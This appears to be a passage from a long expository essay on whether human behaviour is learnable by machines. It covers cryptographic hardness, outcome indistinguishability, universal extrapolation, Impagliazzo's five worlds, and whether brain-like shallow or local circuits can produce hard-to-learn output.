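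An evaluator for the same set is simple to write, because checking a signature is easy and all valid pairs are equally likely. Recognising members is thus a different problem from producing them. Kalavasis and colleagues make the difference starker by adding decoys to the family, which are sets that contain the valid pairs and also every invalid pair, each marked with a tag. A learner can always find a rule that fits its examples by choosing a set whose tag it has never seen, but the rule is useless for sampling. With 256-bit signatures, only one in 2²⁵⁶ of the strings it covers is a valid pair.

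### Who is judging

An imitation has to satisfy only one judge, rather than every possible judge as a generator must. This matters a great deal for processes that can't be predicted efficiently. If the original prints the output of a pseudorandom generator, an imitator can print coin tosses instead, and by definition no efficient judge without the seed can tell the two apart.

The same goes for a pseudorandom function. The imitator picks a random answer to each new question and stores it to reuse if the question is repeated. It needs no examples, and an efficient judge without the key can't tell its answers from the function's, whatever the judge asks. But the imitator is useless for predicting the function's values, and it doesn't generate true pairs either, because almost every pair it produces is wrong.

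A judge who holds the key can recompute each answer. One question with a 128-bit answer is enough to expose the imitator, and 20 yes-or-no questions leave it about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A judge without the key can use a single recorded answer that the learner never saw, if the answer is long enough. With signatures, a judge who can't sign messages can still reject every forgery using only the public key.

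The table compares four processes, assuming the learner has examples and all public information but no secrets. In the second row, the situation is the first half of the generator's output and the response is the second half.

| Process | Predict the response | Evaluate | Generate true pairs | Satisfy an efficient judge without secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (g(y), y) from a one-way permutation | infeasible | easy | easy | easy |
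| Output of a pseudorandom generator | infeasible | infeasible | easy | easy |
| Signed messages | infeasible | easy | infeasible | infeasible |
| Pseudorandom function with a hidden key | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible | easy |

### Imitating a person

None of these theorems is about people, so they apply to human behaviour only by analogy. The question here is what an imitator could still do if some part of that behaviour depended on a hidden key.

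Imitating an unspecified person is the easiest case. Suppose chance events in each person's life give them their own key, which determines their tastes in some unpredictable way. An imitator who only has to pass for a human being can make up a key, or make up the tastes directly. The judge has never met this person, so has nothing to compare the answers with. Unpredictable individual quirks therefore don't prevent an imitator from passing as an anonymous human, though the imitator still has to get right whatever people have in common.

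What it takes to imitate *one particular person* depends on what the judge knows about them. A judge who has read only the letters that the learner has read is in much the same position as a stranger. The person's sister remembers thousands of answers that are not in the letters. She can use them to catch an invented childhood memory, just as recorded answers can expose an imitator of a pseudorandom function. To convince her, the learner must predict the person's answers, at least on everything she can check.

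The third case is *a judgement that all humans share and can check in one another*, such as whether a sentence in their language sounds right. If these judgements depend on a key, every human judge has it. Suppose speakers call half of new sentences acceptable and agree with each other on 90 per cent of them, but no learner can do better than chance at predicting which ones are acceptable. An imitator that flipped coins would agree with a speaker on only about 50 per cent, so any speaker could expose it in an afternoon.

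Some shared judgements may resemble signatures more than keyed functions. Most people can tell that a joke is funny without being able to write a good one. If learning to write good jokes from examples were as hard as learning to forge signatures from examples, an imitator would fail a test even when the judges couldn't write good jokes either.

So a hidden key would matter most for the claim that machines can learn to behave like humans if everyone had the same key. Nobody has shown that any human judgement depends on such a key, and the analogy gives no reason to think that one does. It does show that human behaviour in general need not be hard to imitate just because individuals are unpredictable.

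### Passing a fixed set of tests

If the judge is limited to a fixed set of tests, there is a positive result that needs no assumption about how the behaviour arises. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, were interested in programs that assign probabilities to one-off events, such as a patient's surviving for five years. Nature draws an individual i and an outcome o* that is either 0 or 1. A predictor p gives the probability that the outcome is 1, and tossing a coin with that bias gives a simulated outcome õ. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests if, for every test A in the class,

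|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In words, no test accepts real outcomes and simulated ones at rates more than ε apart. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which Nature has fixed the outcome as 1 for half of the individuals and 0 for the rest, but no efficient observer can tell who is in which half. Like the coin-flipping imitator, a predictor that gives everyone a probability of 1/2 passes every efficient test, even though it is wrong about every individual.

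They build such predictors by repeated correction, and the simplest version takes only a few lines. Start with p = 1/2 for everyone. If some test tells real outcomes from simulated ones, let w(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0), which measures how far the test favours outcome 1 for individual i. The gap between the two acceptance rates is the average of (p*(i) − p(i))·w(i), where p* is Nature's true probability. If the gap is above ε, replace p with p + εw, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. (If it is below −ε, subtract instead.) The average squared distance between p and p* changes by at most

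−2ε·ε + ε² = −ε².

It started at no more than 1/4 and can't fall below zero, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.05. The learner doesn't need to know p*, because it can estimate the acceptance rates from examples.

Each correction adds one test to the predictor, so the predictor's size is roughly the size of a test divided by ε², regardless of nature's complexity. In this sense a weaker version of premise 3 is true. For a fixed list of simple tests, a learner can efficiently find an imitation of *any* behaviour distribution with yes-or-no responses, whether or not a bounded process produced it. But the imitation need not be close to the true distribution, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection would reveal.

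The predictor may have to be much larger if a judge can query it or read its code. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the survival program with one of four levels of access. The board can see only outcomes, see the program's predictions for the same patients as well, query the program about any patient, or read its code. At the first two levels, the size grows as above. If each test may make q queries, every correction can put q copies of the old predictor inside the new one, multiplying its size by q. With 10 queries and ε = 0.1, which allows 25 corrections, the predictor could grow by a factor of 10²⁵. For a board that reads the code, the bound is d raised to a power that is exponential in 1/ε², where d is the length of a patient's description.

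Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. A test with query access can use the predictor's answers in its own computation. It might check the answers to a hard problem by using the predictor's answers to a slightly easier one, then move to a harder problem, and so on. Quick tests can therefore force the predictor to solve problems far beyond what the tests could solve alone. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if counting groups of mutually linked points in a network is as slow as it seems, then for some *efficiently samplable* Natures the predictor's size can't be a fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε. So even when a bounded process produces the data, there may be no efficient imitation that passes tests of this kind.

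The learner may also struggle to find a test that its current model fails. It can try every test on a list of a thousand, but the class of all tests up to some size is exponentially large. That class includes a test with the hidden key written into it, which accepts only correct answers. A small predictor that passes every test in the class exists, because the keyed function is one. No efficient learner can find such a predictor, for the same reasons that none can learn the function. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) therefore assumes that the class of tests is efficiently learnable, meaning roughly that a learner can efficiently find a test that its current model fails.

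Hu and colleagues imitate a single object that is too large to read in full, such as a function with exponentially many inputs. This fits one particular person, since there is only one of them and nobody could record their responses to every possible situation. The learner receives random inputs with their answers and returns a program that answers questions as if it held a complete function.

Hu and colleagues also require *truthfulness*: the imitation must have some global property exactly, even though no feasible test could check it. Suppose a function has a million inputs and answers 1 on exactly 500,000 of them. An imitation that tosses a coin for each input will typically be off by about 500. A judge who sees a few random answers won't notice, but the imitation is not truthful. To fix the total, Hu and colleagues assign a count of 500,000 ones to the whole set of inputs and divide it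 between the two halves, then between the quarters, and so on. The learner has to estimate each split from examples, and the errors build up. They therefore stop partway down and determine the remaining counts through a game between one player who assigns them and another who picks the tests.

Rare behaviour is harder to imitate, because it barely affects an average over all situations. In a large network where few people know each other, a model with no links passes every test that allows an error of 5 per cent of all possible pairs. Hu and colleagues therefore judge the model on randomly chosen links that exist, and find efficient learners for certain sparse networks, such as those without dense patches. Similarly, if a person does something in only one situation out of 10,000, an imitation that leaves out only this will pass any test with ε = 0.05 on randomly chosen situations. A judge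 who cares about that behaviour has to test the situations where it occurs, and the learner needs examples of them.

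## When every efficient process would be learnable

If one-way functions exist, some efficient processes are unlearnable. Conversely, if there are no one-way functions, a single learner can learn to predict nearly everything that efficient processes produce. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) wrote in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". *Extrapolation* means estimating the probability of each possible next item in a sequence from the items so far. They preferred this word to "learning", which they thought had "distracting psychological connotations".

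Premise 3 therefore has an exact condition. If we allow the learner to fail in rare cases, the premise is true if and only if one-way functions do not exist. (A function could be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others. The equivalence then holds separately for each range of lengths.)

### The five worlds

The condition holds in three of Impagliazzo's five possible worlds. The most favorable to learning is Algorithmica, where P = NP or something close to it. A computer there could learn to parse English from enough correct and incorrect sentences, with no built-in grammar, provided that people use a simple procedure. It could also learn to mimic any person, so identifying someone at a distance would require a physical measurement.

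In Pessiland, many problems are hard on typical instances, but there are no one-way functions. Professor Grouse could set problems that the young Gauss couldn't solve, but Grouse wouldn't know the answers either. Impagliazzo considers this the worst of his five worlds. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, suggest calling it Learnabilica instead, because machines there could forecast the weather extremely well and learn almost any efficient process. Finding the shortest rule that fits some data might still be infeasible, even though predicting as well as that rule would be easy.

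| World | Are some NP problems hard on typical instances? | Do one-way functions exist? | Can a learner predict nearly every efficient process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | yes |
| Heuristica | no | no | yes |
| Pessiland | yes | no | yes |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes, and strangers can agree on a secret in public | no |

Most cryptographers think we live in one of the last two.

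### Learning by inverting

*Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993) gave the simplest proof that learning is possible if one-way functions don't exist. The proof covers processes that always give the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. Suppose one efficient procedure tosses coins to draw a "person", meaning a string of hidden bits that determines the answer to every question, and another tosses coins to draw the questions. Let F be the function that maps all these coin tosses to the list of questions with the person's answers.

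Because F is easy to compute, an efficient procedure can invert it on typical outputs if there are no one-way functions. The learner gives this procedure a real list of questions and answers, and gets back coin tosses that would have produced the same list. These coin tosses specify a person, perhaps a different one, who would have answered every question on the list the same way. The learner then uses this person's answers to new questions to predict the original person's answers.

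The substitute is reliable because, by the counting argument in the first section, any candidate that fits every example will almost certainly predict new answers well too, given enough examples. The hard part was finding such a candidate, and the inverter does that.

Blum and colleagues also show how to turn a hard-to-predict family into a cipher. Two friends share the description of one member of the family, such as a simulated person who says yes to about half of all questions. To send a 1, one friend sends a random question to which the simulated person would say yes, and to send a 0, a random question to which the person would say no. The other friend decodes the message by running the simulation. An eavesdropper who could decode it noticeably better than by guessing could also predict the person's answers. So if any family of human-like simulations were unpredictable in this strong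 sense, people could use it to send secret messages.

This proof assumes that the person and the situations are drawn independently, but people choose many of their own situations. It also assumes that a person's response to a given situation is fixed, but people's responses vary. Hirahara and Nanashima remove both restrictions by using the more general method that Impagliazzo and Levin had sketched.

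### Betting on every program at once

The general method adapts Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. A universal machine, a computer that can run any program, is fed random bits. It treats the first few bits as a program and the rest as that program's coin tosses, and it stops after T steps. The *universal distribution* assigns to each string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Shorter programs come up more often, with a given 10-bit program appearing about once in 1,024 runs and a given 20-bit program about once in a million. The universal distribution is therefore a mixture of all efficient processes, weighted towards simple ones.

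To predict the next bit of a sequence, a forecaster compares the probability of the sequence so far followed by 0 with its probability followed by 1. If the first is three times the second, the forecast is a 75 per cent chance of 0. Solomonoff's version had no time limit, and no computer can calculate it. With a time limit, the calculation is possible in principle, but the obvious method is to run the machine on all 2ᵀ inputs.

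Sampling from the universal distribution is easy because you only have to run the machine on random bits, but computing its probabilities is much harder. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), computing them is feasible, roughly speaking, exactly when one-way functions do not exist. If they do exist, the universal distribution is another distribution with an efficient generator but no efficient evaluator.

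Impagliazzo and Levin estimate the probabilities with an inverter. Suppose one in 1,024 inputs makes the machine print x. A random list of 32 inputs probably contains none of these, while a random list of 32,768 contains about 32. If we try random lists of 2, 4, 8, 16 inputs and so on, the first to contain such an input should have about 2¹⁰ entries, so we estimate the probability of x as about 2⁻¹⁰.

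A formula can generate each list from short labels, so the lists don't have to be written out. With randomly chosen numbers a and b, the label r stands for the input ar + b. Checking whether a list contains an input that prints x then means finding a label that leads to x, which requires inverting an easily computed function. For every x, the estimated exponent is within 3 of the true one for at least two-thirds of the choices of a and b. A refined version estimates the probability to within a factor of 1 + ε. Impagliazzo and Levin left out the proof of this refinement, and Hirahara and Nanashima published what they call the first written proof 33 years later.

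### Why the errors run out

The forecaster's bets cover every program, most of which have nothing to do with the process it is watching. It still ends up predicting well, and the proof is short. Suppose the true process D has a sampler with a description of d bits, including whatever hidden state it starts with. With probability at least 2^(−O(d)), the random bits fed to the universal machine start with this description, and then the machine behaves exactly like D. (O(d) means at most some constant times d.) So for any sequence of outputs y₁, …, yₘ, the universal distribution Q satisfies

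Q(y₁, …, yₘ) ≥ 2^(−O(d)) · D(y₁, …, yₘ).

If a forecaster gives an outcome probability p, its surprise when that outcome occurs is log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and ten bits for a one-in-1,024 event. The inequality means that, over the whole sequence, a forecaster using Q has at most O(d) bits more surprise than one who knows the process. This bound does not grow with the sequence's length m, so the average excess per round is at most O(d)/m.

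For example, if a process has a 3-bit description and a share of 1/8, the total excess is at most 3 bits, or an average of at most 0.01 bits a round over 300 rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess of 0.01 bits in a round implies a total variation distance of at most 0.06 between the forecast and the true distribution.

The excess is above ε² in at most a fraction O(d)/(mε²) of rounds, because otherwise the average would be too high. Setting this fraction equal to δ gives m = O(d/(ε²δ)). The forecast in a round chosen at random from these m rounds is then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.

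### Eve learns to impersonate Bob

The proof doesn't assume that the rounds are alike, so it also covers processes that change over time. *Learning to Impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum, 2006) introduced the problem of learning such processes. Alice and Bob share a secret that helps Alice recognise impostors. Eve overhears their conversation and tries to imitate Bob's next message well enough that even Alice can't tell the difference. Bob may adapt to earlier events, toss private coins, and keep a hidden state that changes after every message. Naor and Rothblum call this an *adaptively changing distribution*. It is a better model of a person than a fixed table of answers, and Alice is in much the same position as the sister in the previous section.

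Naor and Rothblum's Eve knows the program that Bob runs but not the secret. She keeps track of how likely each possible secret is, given what she has heard. If nearly all the probability lies on secrets that lead to similar predictions for Bob's next message, she can already imitate him. Otherwise, the likely secrets lead to different predictions, and Naor and Rothblum prove that hearing the message reduces her uncertainty about the secret by at least ε²δ/32 bits on average. An s-bit secret starts with at most s bits of uncertainty, so this can happen only a limited number of times, and she succeeds after O(s/(ε²δ²)) messages. This Eve may need exponential time. An efficient Eve can impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

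Eve succeeds if she can predict as well as Alice could from the initial secret and the conversation. She can't reasonably be expected to match someone who knows Bob's current state, because Bob might toss a coin today and announce the result tomorrow.

Hirahara and Nanashima's learner doesn't need to know Bob's program, because the universal distribution covers it. It also needs fewer messages, O(s/(ε²δ)). The learner stops listening at a random round. Naor and Rothblum had thought that Eve must know the program to decide when to stop, since Bob might behave in some fixed way for a million rounds and only then start to use the secret. Such a sudden change will spoil some forecasts, but the limit on total excess surprise means that the spoiled rounds are a small share of a long sequence.

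### Tasks that stand or fall together

Hirahara and Nanashima use the same method to prove that each of the following tasks is feasible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. In each case, the learner has to succeed on average over the processes that some efficient procedure draws.

- Imitating any adaptively changing process.
- Learning to sample from an unknown samplable distribution.
- Predicting responses almost as well as the best possible predictor, even when the responses vary.
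- Predicting an efficiently computable function on random inputs slightly better than a coin toss, after asking for its value on inputs of the learner's choice.

The last task looks far easier than the first, but the sealed-box test described earlier shows that a learner that could do it for every such function would break pseudorandom functions. Pseudorandom functions can be built from any one-way function, so if there are no pseudorandom functions, there are no one-way functions either. Universal extrapolation is then possible, which makes it possible to do the other three tasks.

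Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor draws many imitated responses to the same situation and chooses the most common one, because this predicts better than a single imitated response. Suppose someone orders tea two times in three and coffee otherwise. A perfect imitator does the same, so it matches the person's choice with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, while always guessing tea is right 2/3 of the time.

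These results concern ordinary computers, and premise 2 may need a quantum one. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) describes a similar equivalence due to Hiroka, Hsieh and Morimae. It replaces one-way functions with *one-way puzzles*, which an efficient quantum procedure can produce along with their solutions but no such procedure can solve from the puzzle alone. One-way puzzles exist if and only if it is hard, on average, to learn distributions that quantum computers can sample, when the learner must return a member of the same family. Learnability in the quantum case is therefore still conditional, but the condition is that one-way puzzles do not exist.

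### How much behaviour would a learner need?

The bound s/(ε²δ) lets us make a rough estimate for people. Take ε = δ = 0.1, so that the forecast is within 0.1 of the true distribution in at least nine rounds out of ten. Then

s/(0.1² × 0.1) = 1,000 × s.

The table shows the result for two guesses about the size of the hidden state, one based on a genome with 3 billion letters of 2 bits each and the other on a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells) that store 5 bits each. Both calculations assume that a person produces one response a second, day and night, for 80 years. The constant in the bound is unknown and is set to 1 here.

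| Hidden state | Size s in bits | Rounds needed | Lifetimes of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹² | about 2,400 |
| Synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 200 million |

Even if one-way functions didn't exist, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that anyone could learn to imitate a particular person from that person's behaviour alone. This difficulty is partly inherent, since Naor and Rothblum prove that for some processes even a learner with unlimited computing power needs on the order of s/ε rounds. For the genome, that would be about 24 lifetimes.

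But these figures may be far too pessimistic for people. A learner only has to find out what affects its predictions, so it can ignore the strength of a synapse that makes no difference to behaviour. Eve likewise stops when the remaining possible secrets lead to similar predictions. Naor and Rothblum also show that s can be replaced by Eve's initial uncertainty about the secret, so a learner can get everything that people have in common from data about other people. If a learner who knew the typical human genome were missing only 10 million bits about a particular person's, the figure for the genome would fall by a factor of 600, to about four lifetimes.

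### Hidden states that are hard to reach

The learner may fail on rare hidden states, so someone might suggest that brains are among the rare cases. Hirahara and Nanashima identify which hidden states are difficult for their learner, using a quantity called *computational depth*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, with no time limit. Let Qᵗ(x) be the probability that the universal machine, fed with random bits, prints x within t steps. The computational depth of x is

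cdᵗ(x) = log₂(1/Qᵗ(x)) − K(x).

A string is deep if it has a short description but a fast procedure is very unlikely to produce it. For example, suppose a simple rule generates 1,000 complicated board games, and a 1,000-bit string records which player wins each game with perfect play. A program of a few hundred bits could print this string by searching every line of play, but it would take an astronomical amount of time. If there is no faster method, a fast program would have to contain most of the answers or guess them, so the string's depth would be in the hundreds.

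If there are no one-way functions, the learner's running time is polynomial in 2 to the power of the depth of the hidden state. A depth of 10 adds a factor of about 1,000, raised to some fixed power, while a depth of 500 is hopeless. The amount of data needed does not depend on depth. (The universal learner also takes time exponential in the depth of the description of the process itself. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that this is a constant, though it could be a huge one.)

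Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings. If t is large enough compared with the running time of the process, the probability that its output has a depth above k is at most 2^(−k + log₂ t + O(1)). If t is a trillion steps, log₂ t is about 40, so a depth above 60 has a probability of about one in a million, up to a constant factor. This is because there are few short programs, and so few strings with short descriptions. If a process prints each of its outputs with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, it will rarely print one whose shortest description is much less than n bits long. The universal distribution therefore gives its typical outputs nearly the same probability as the process does, so the two terms in the definition of depth are usually close.

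So if an efficient process drew the hidden state of a brain, that state is almost certainly shallow. This does not imply that the brain is learnable, because a random key is shallow too. The shortest description of 128 coin tosses is usually about 128 bits long, and a program that copies out its own coin tosses prints that same sequence with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the depth is close to zero. A natural process could generate such a key as easily as a person can toss coins. If one-way functions exist, a pseudorandom function with this key is unlearnable even though the key is shallow. The argument that no natural process could have produced a hard hidden state works only if one-way functions do not exist.

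A guarantee for *every* possible hidden state, including deep ones, also requires a stricter condition. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) rank five "learning paradises" from strongest to weakest and prove that each implies the next. A learner in the strongest can extrapolate every sequence that a short, fast program generates, while a learner in the weakest only beats a coin toss on typical functions and inputs. The absence of one-way functions gives the weakest paradise, which they already consider far beyond current theory and practice.

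The second-strongest paradise, in which a learner can learn to sample from every distribution with a short, fast sampler, also rules out *auxiliary-input one-way functions*. These are families of functions, each labelled by a public string, such that every efficient inverter fails for some of the labels. They could exist even if ordinary one-way functions don't. Hirahara and Nanashima note that nobody has been able to rule them out even by assuming that all NP problems are easy on average, and that the usual kind of proof, which treats procedures as black boxes, cannot rule them out from that assumption.

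### Inverting one particular process

Learning one particular process doesn't require every efficient function to be invertible. In the proof by Blum and colleagues, the learner inverts only F, the function that turns coin tosses into this family's questions and answers. If F is easy to invert, the family is learnable even in Minicrypt.

Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with distributional inverters*, prove a related result that also relies on inverting a single sampler, in this case the one that generates the situations. They start from a learner that works only on uniformly random strings and may ask questions of its choice. Let S be the sampler that turns coin tosses r into a situation, and let f be the function to be learned. The learner first learns the combined function f(S(r)), whose input r is uniformly random. Given a new situation x, it inverts S to find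 coin tosses that lead to x, and applies what it has learned to them.

Some samplers are provably easy to invert. If each bit of a situation is independently 1 with probability 1/4, the sampler can toss two coins per bit and print 1 if both come up heads. An inverter then returns two heads for each 1 and, for each 0, picks one of the other three combinations at random. Binnendyk and colleagues use samplers of this type to extend a known learner for a class of simple circuits from uniformly random inputs to inputs with independent, biased bits.

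However, their result requires that the functions already be learnable on uniformly random inputs, which pseudorandom functions are not. So inverting the process that generates everyday situations would not be enough to learn how a person responds to them. The learner would need to invert the process that produces the responses.

When responses vary, it also matters which hidden state the inverter returns. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a modern definition. A sampler M takes an input x and random bits r and outputs M(x; r). The inverter N receives x and the output and returns a guess at r. The pair (guess, output) must have nearly the same distribution as the pair (true r, output). So N must return each r that could have produced the output about as often as that r would be the true one.

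Suppose someone has turned down three dinner invitations. Given everything we know, the chance is 50 per cent that they dislike the host, 30 per cent that they work in the evenings, and 20 per cent that they are ill. They would accept an invitation to lunch only if they work in the evenings. An inverter that returns the three explanations with the right frequencies leads to a 30 per cent forecast that they will accept. One that always returns "ill" also explains all three refusals, but leads to a forecast of zero.

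For a brain, the inverter would take a record of situations and responses and produce a plausible hidden state, including wiring, memories and past chance events. The learner would then run this state forward to see what the person might do next. The state need not be the true one, because states that lead to the same behaviour are equally good. If the brain's responses depended on a pseudorandom function, the inverter would have to find a key that fits the record, which is infeasible.

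Being able to invert a process is sufficient for learning it, but not necessary. Suppose a process draws a hidden x, computes y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and prints the same y every day. Nobody can feasibly recover x, but after the first day anyone can predict the rest. Similarly, a person's behaviour could be predictable even if their inner life were impossible to reconstruct. The parts a learner couldn't reconstruct would be an obstacle only if new behaviour kept depending on them.

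## Whether physical limits on brains rule out hard-to-learn output

A brain is much more limited than an arbitrary polynomial-time process. Its cells are slow and noisy, and each connects to only a tiny share of the others. Someone could therefore expect processes this limited to be learnable even if many efficient processes are not. But a limit supports this view only if it excludes every process that produces pseudorandom output, and most of the obvious limits do not.

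### Few steps in sequence

Nerve cells take a few milliseconds to respond, and people recognise a face in a few hundred milliseconds. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded in 1982 that the brain must complete such tasks in about 100 sequential steps, although billions of cells can work in parallel at each step. This *100-step argument* seems to rule out the brain using the tree construction of Goldreich and colleagues, which needs 128 rounds for a 128-bit input.

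In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold found a pseudorandom function that avoids the long walk down the tree. Its hidden key is a list of random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, while a large prime p and a base g are public. For an input with bits x₁, …, xₙ, the answer is

F(x) = g^(a₀ · ∏ aᵢ) mod p,

where the product covers the positions i at which xᵢ is 1, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. As a toy example, take p = 23, g = 2 and the key 3, 5, 7, 4. For the input 101, the first and third bits select 5 and 4, so the exponent is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, and 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. You could reach the same answer through a tree, starting from 2³ and raising the value to the next key number at every 1. But successive powers combine into a single product, so a circuit can multiply all the selected numbers at once.

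These circuits consist of *threshold gates*, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some limit. A threshold gate is also the textbook simplification of a nerve cell. Networks of these gates can multiply a list of numbers in a fixed number of layers, however long the list. Raising g to a power then takes one more multiplication of this kind, using stored values from the list g, g², g⁴ and so on. The function therefore needs far fewer than 100 layers. The function is pseudorandom if no efficient algorithm given gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. Widely used methods for agreeing on a secret in public rely on the same assumption.

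Kearns and Valiant had already shown that an efficient learner for shallow threshold networks would break the RSA cipher. To decode an RSA message, the recipient raises it to a secret power, which normally takes hundreds of multiplications in sequence. Kearns and Valiant let each situation consist of a coded message together with its repeated squares. A shallow network that contains the secret only has to multiply some of these squares to recover the original message. Anyone can make examples without the secret, by picking a message first and encoding it with the public key. An eavesdropper could therefore train the learner on homemade examples and use it on other people's messages. (Everyday situations don't come with their own squares attached, but Naor and Reingold's function doesn't need that help.)

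A limit on depth does make learning easier if the gates are weaker. A network with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can't even approximate the parity of a long string. Servedio explains that such a network nearly agrees with a sum of terms that each involve only a few input bits, and when the inputs are uniformly random, a learner can estimate the weight of every term from examples. For n input bits, the number of steps is n raised to a power that grows slowly with n. This is much less than exponential, but with 1,000 input bits and an exponent of only 10, it is already 10³⁰. A learner that can request the outputs for inputs it chooses can even learn networks that include parity gates. Nobody has found a comparable method for networks of threshold gates, and if Naor and Reingold's function is secure, none exists.

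### Local wiring

If every response bit depended on only four bits of a 128-bit situation, a learner could try each of the roughly 10.7 million groups of four bits, tabulate the answers for the group's 16 possible settings, and keep the group whose table fits. Such local wiring would make responses easy to learn, but only if there were a single layer of it. If each cell takes input from 1,000 others, three layers are enough for one cell to depend on a billion.

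Locality is also no obstacle between a hidden state and the output. Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz proved in 2004 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on just four bits of the seed. Their method breaks a long computation into small pieces and masks each piece with extra random bits. To see how, take a bit y that is the parity of four hidden bits a, b, c and d. Instead of printing y, a process can toss three coins r₁, r₂ and r₃ and print the parities of four small groups:

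a + r₁,  r₁ + b + r₂,  r₂ + c + r₃,  r₃ + d.

If the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the coins come up 0, 1, 1, the process prints 1, 1, 1, 0. Each coin is added into two printed bits, so the coins cancel in the total, which is odd exactly when y, the parity of the hidden bits, is 1. The printed bits are otherwise random, so an observer learns y and nothing more. Each printed bit depends on at most three hidden bits and coins. Applebaum and colleagues do the same for more complicated computations, where each piece is a product of up to three bits plus a mask, so it depends on at most four bits. Their generators stretch the seed only slightly, but even this makes part of the output infeasible to predict from the rest.

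The same holds for quantum processes, which matter because premise 2 may need a quantum computer. *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* (Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang, 2024) constructs *pseudorandom unitaries*, which are quantum operations that no efficient quantum experiment can tell from completely random ones. It builds them from small pseudorandom operations on overlapping patches of quantum bits. Earlier constructions needed a number of layers polynomial in the number of quantum bits. This one needs only a power of the logarithm of that number, even if the quantum bits sit in a line and each interacts only with its neighbours. If the number of layers grows as the cube of the logarithm, the process takes only eight times as long for a million quantum bits as for 1,000. Few physicists expect a warm brain to run circuits like these, but the result counts against any general claim that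 a physical process must run for a long time, or connect distant parts, before its output becomes too hard to learn.

### Very simple networks

Even tiny shallow networks can be hard to learn. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) studies samplers that pass random numbers from a bell curve through one hidden layer to produce an output. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. With d random inputs, each output number combines only about log d/log log d hidden units, which is around five for a million inputs, up to a constant factor. The output can be far from bell-curve noise in total variation distance, but a large class of learners cannot efficiently tell the two apart.

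The data can be built to differ from a bell curve in only one hidden direction. Consider a variable that takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Its average is 0, the average of its square is 1, and the average of its fourth power is 3, just as for a standard bell curve. The averages first differ at the sixth power, where they are 9 for this variable and 15 for the bell curve. Suppose a cloud of points in 1,000 dimensions follows this variable along the hidden direction and a bell curve along all the others. A learner who measures the averages of single coordinates, or of products of up to five, can't tell this cloud apart from one that follows a bell curve in every direction. The first informative averages involve products of six coordinates, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ of these. Chen and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can match as many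 of the bell curve's averages as desired without enormous weights.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers *statistical query* learners, which use the data only to estimate averages, as most popular learning methods do. These learners also fail on parity without noise, which Gaussian elimination solves easily. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence than a cryptographic proof, and they present it as a reason to look for natural conditions that make such samplers learnable. One such condition is having no hidden layer. *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (2019) gives an efficient learner for that case, which works out the weights from the angles between pairs of weight vectors.

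### Limited memory

People can hold only a little information in mind at once, so one question is whether limited memory makes a process learnable. The standard model of a process with limited memory is a *hidden Markov model*. At each step, the process is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. It produces an observation and then moves at random to a next state, and both depend only on the current state.

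For example, suppose a shopkeeper is either rested or tired, and has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same state the next day. When rested, the shopkeeper greets customers warmly 80 per cent of the time, and when tired, 30 per cent. A customer sees only the greetings, and at first thinks the two states equally likely. A warm greeting today raises the probability of "rested" to 73 per cent, and the chance of a warm greeting tomorrow is then 64 per cent. After a cool greeting, it would be 44 per cent.

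Limited memory does not make such a process learnable in general. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, point out that four hidden states are enough to encode parity with noise. The process prints a string of random bits, followed by a noisy report of the parity of the bits in certain secret positions. While printing, it only has to store the latest bit and the running parity, which takes two bits of memory, or four states. The secret is in the rule that decides whether a bit changes the running parity, and this rule varies from one position to the next. If the rule had to be the same at every step, the state would also have to include the position, which for a 512-bit string makes about 2,000 states, or 11 bits of memory. A learner who can't solve parity with noise can't learn to predict the final report. In a brain, the equivalent of the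 secret would be in the wiring, so a small working memory does not guarantee learnability.

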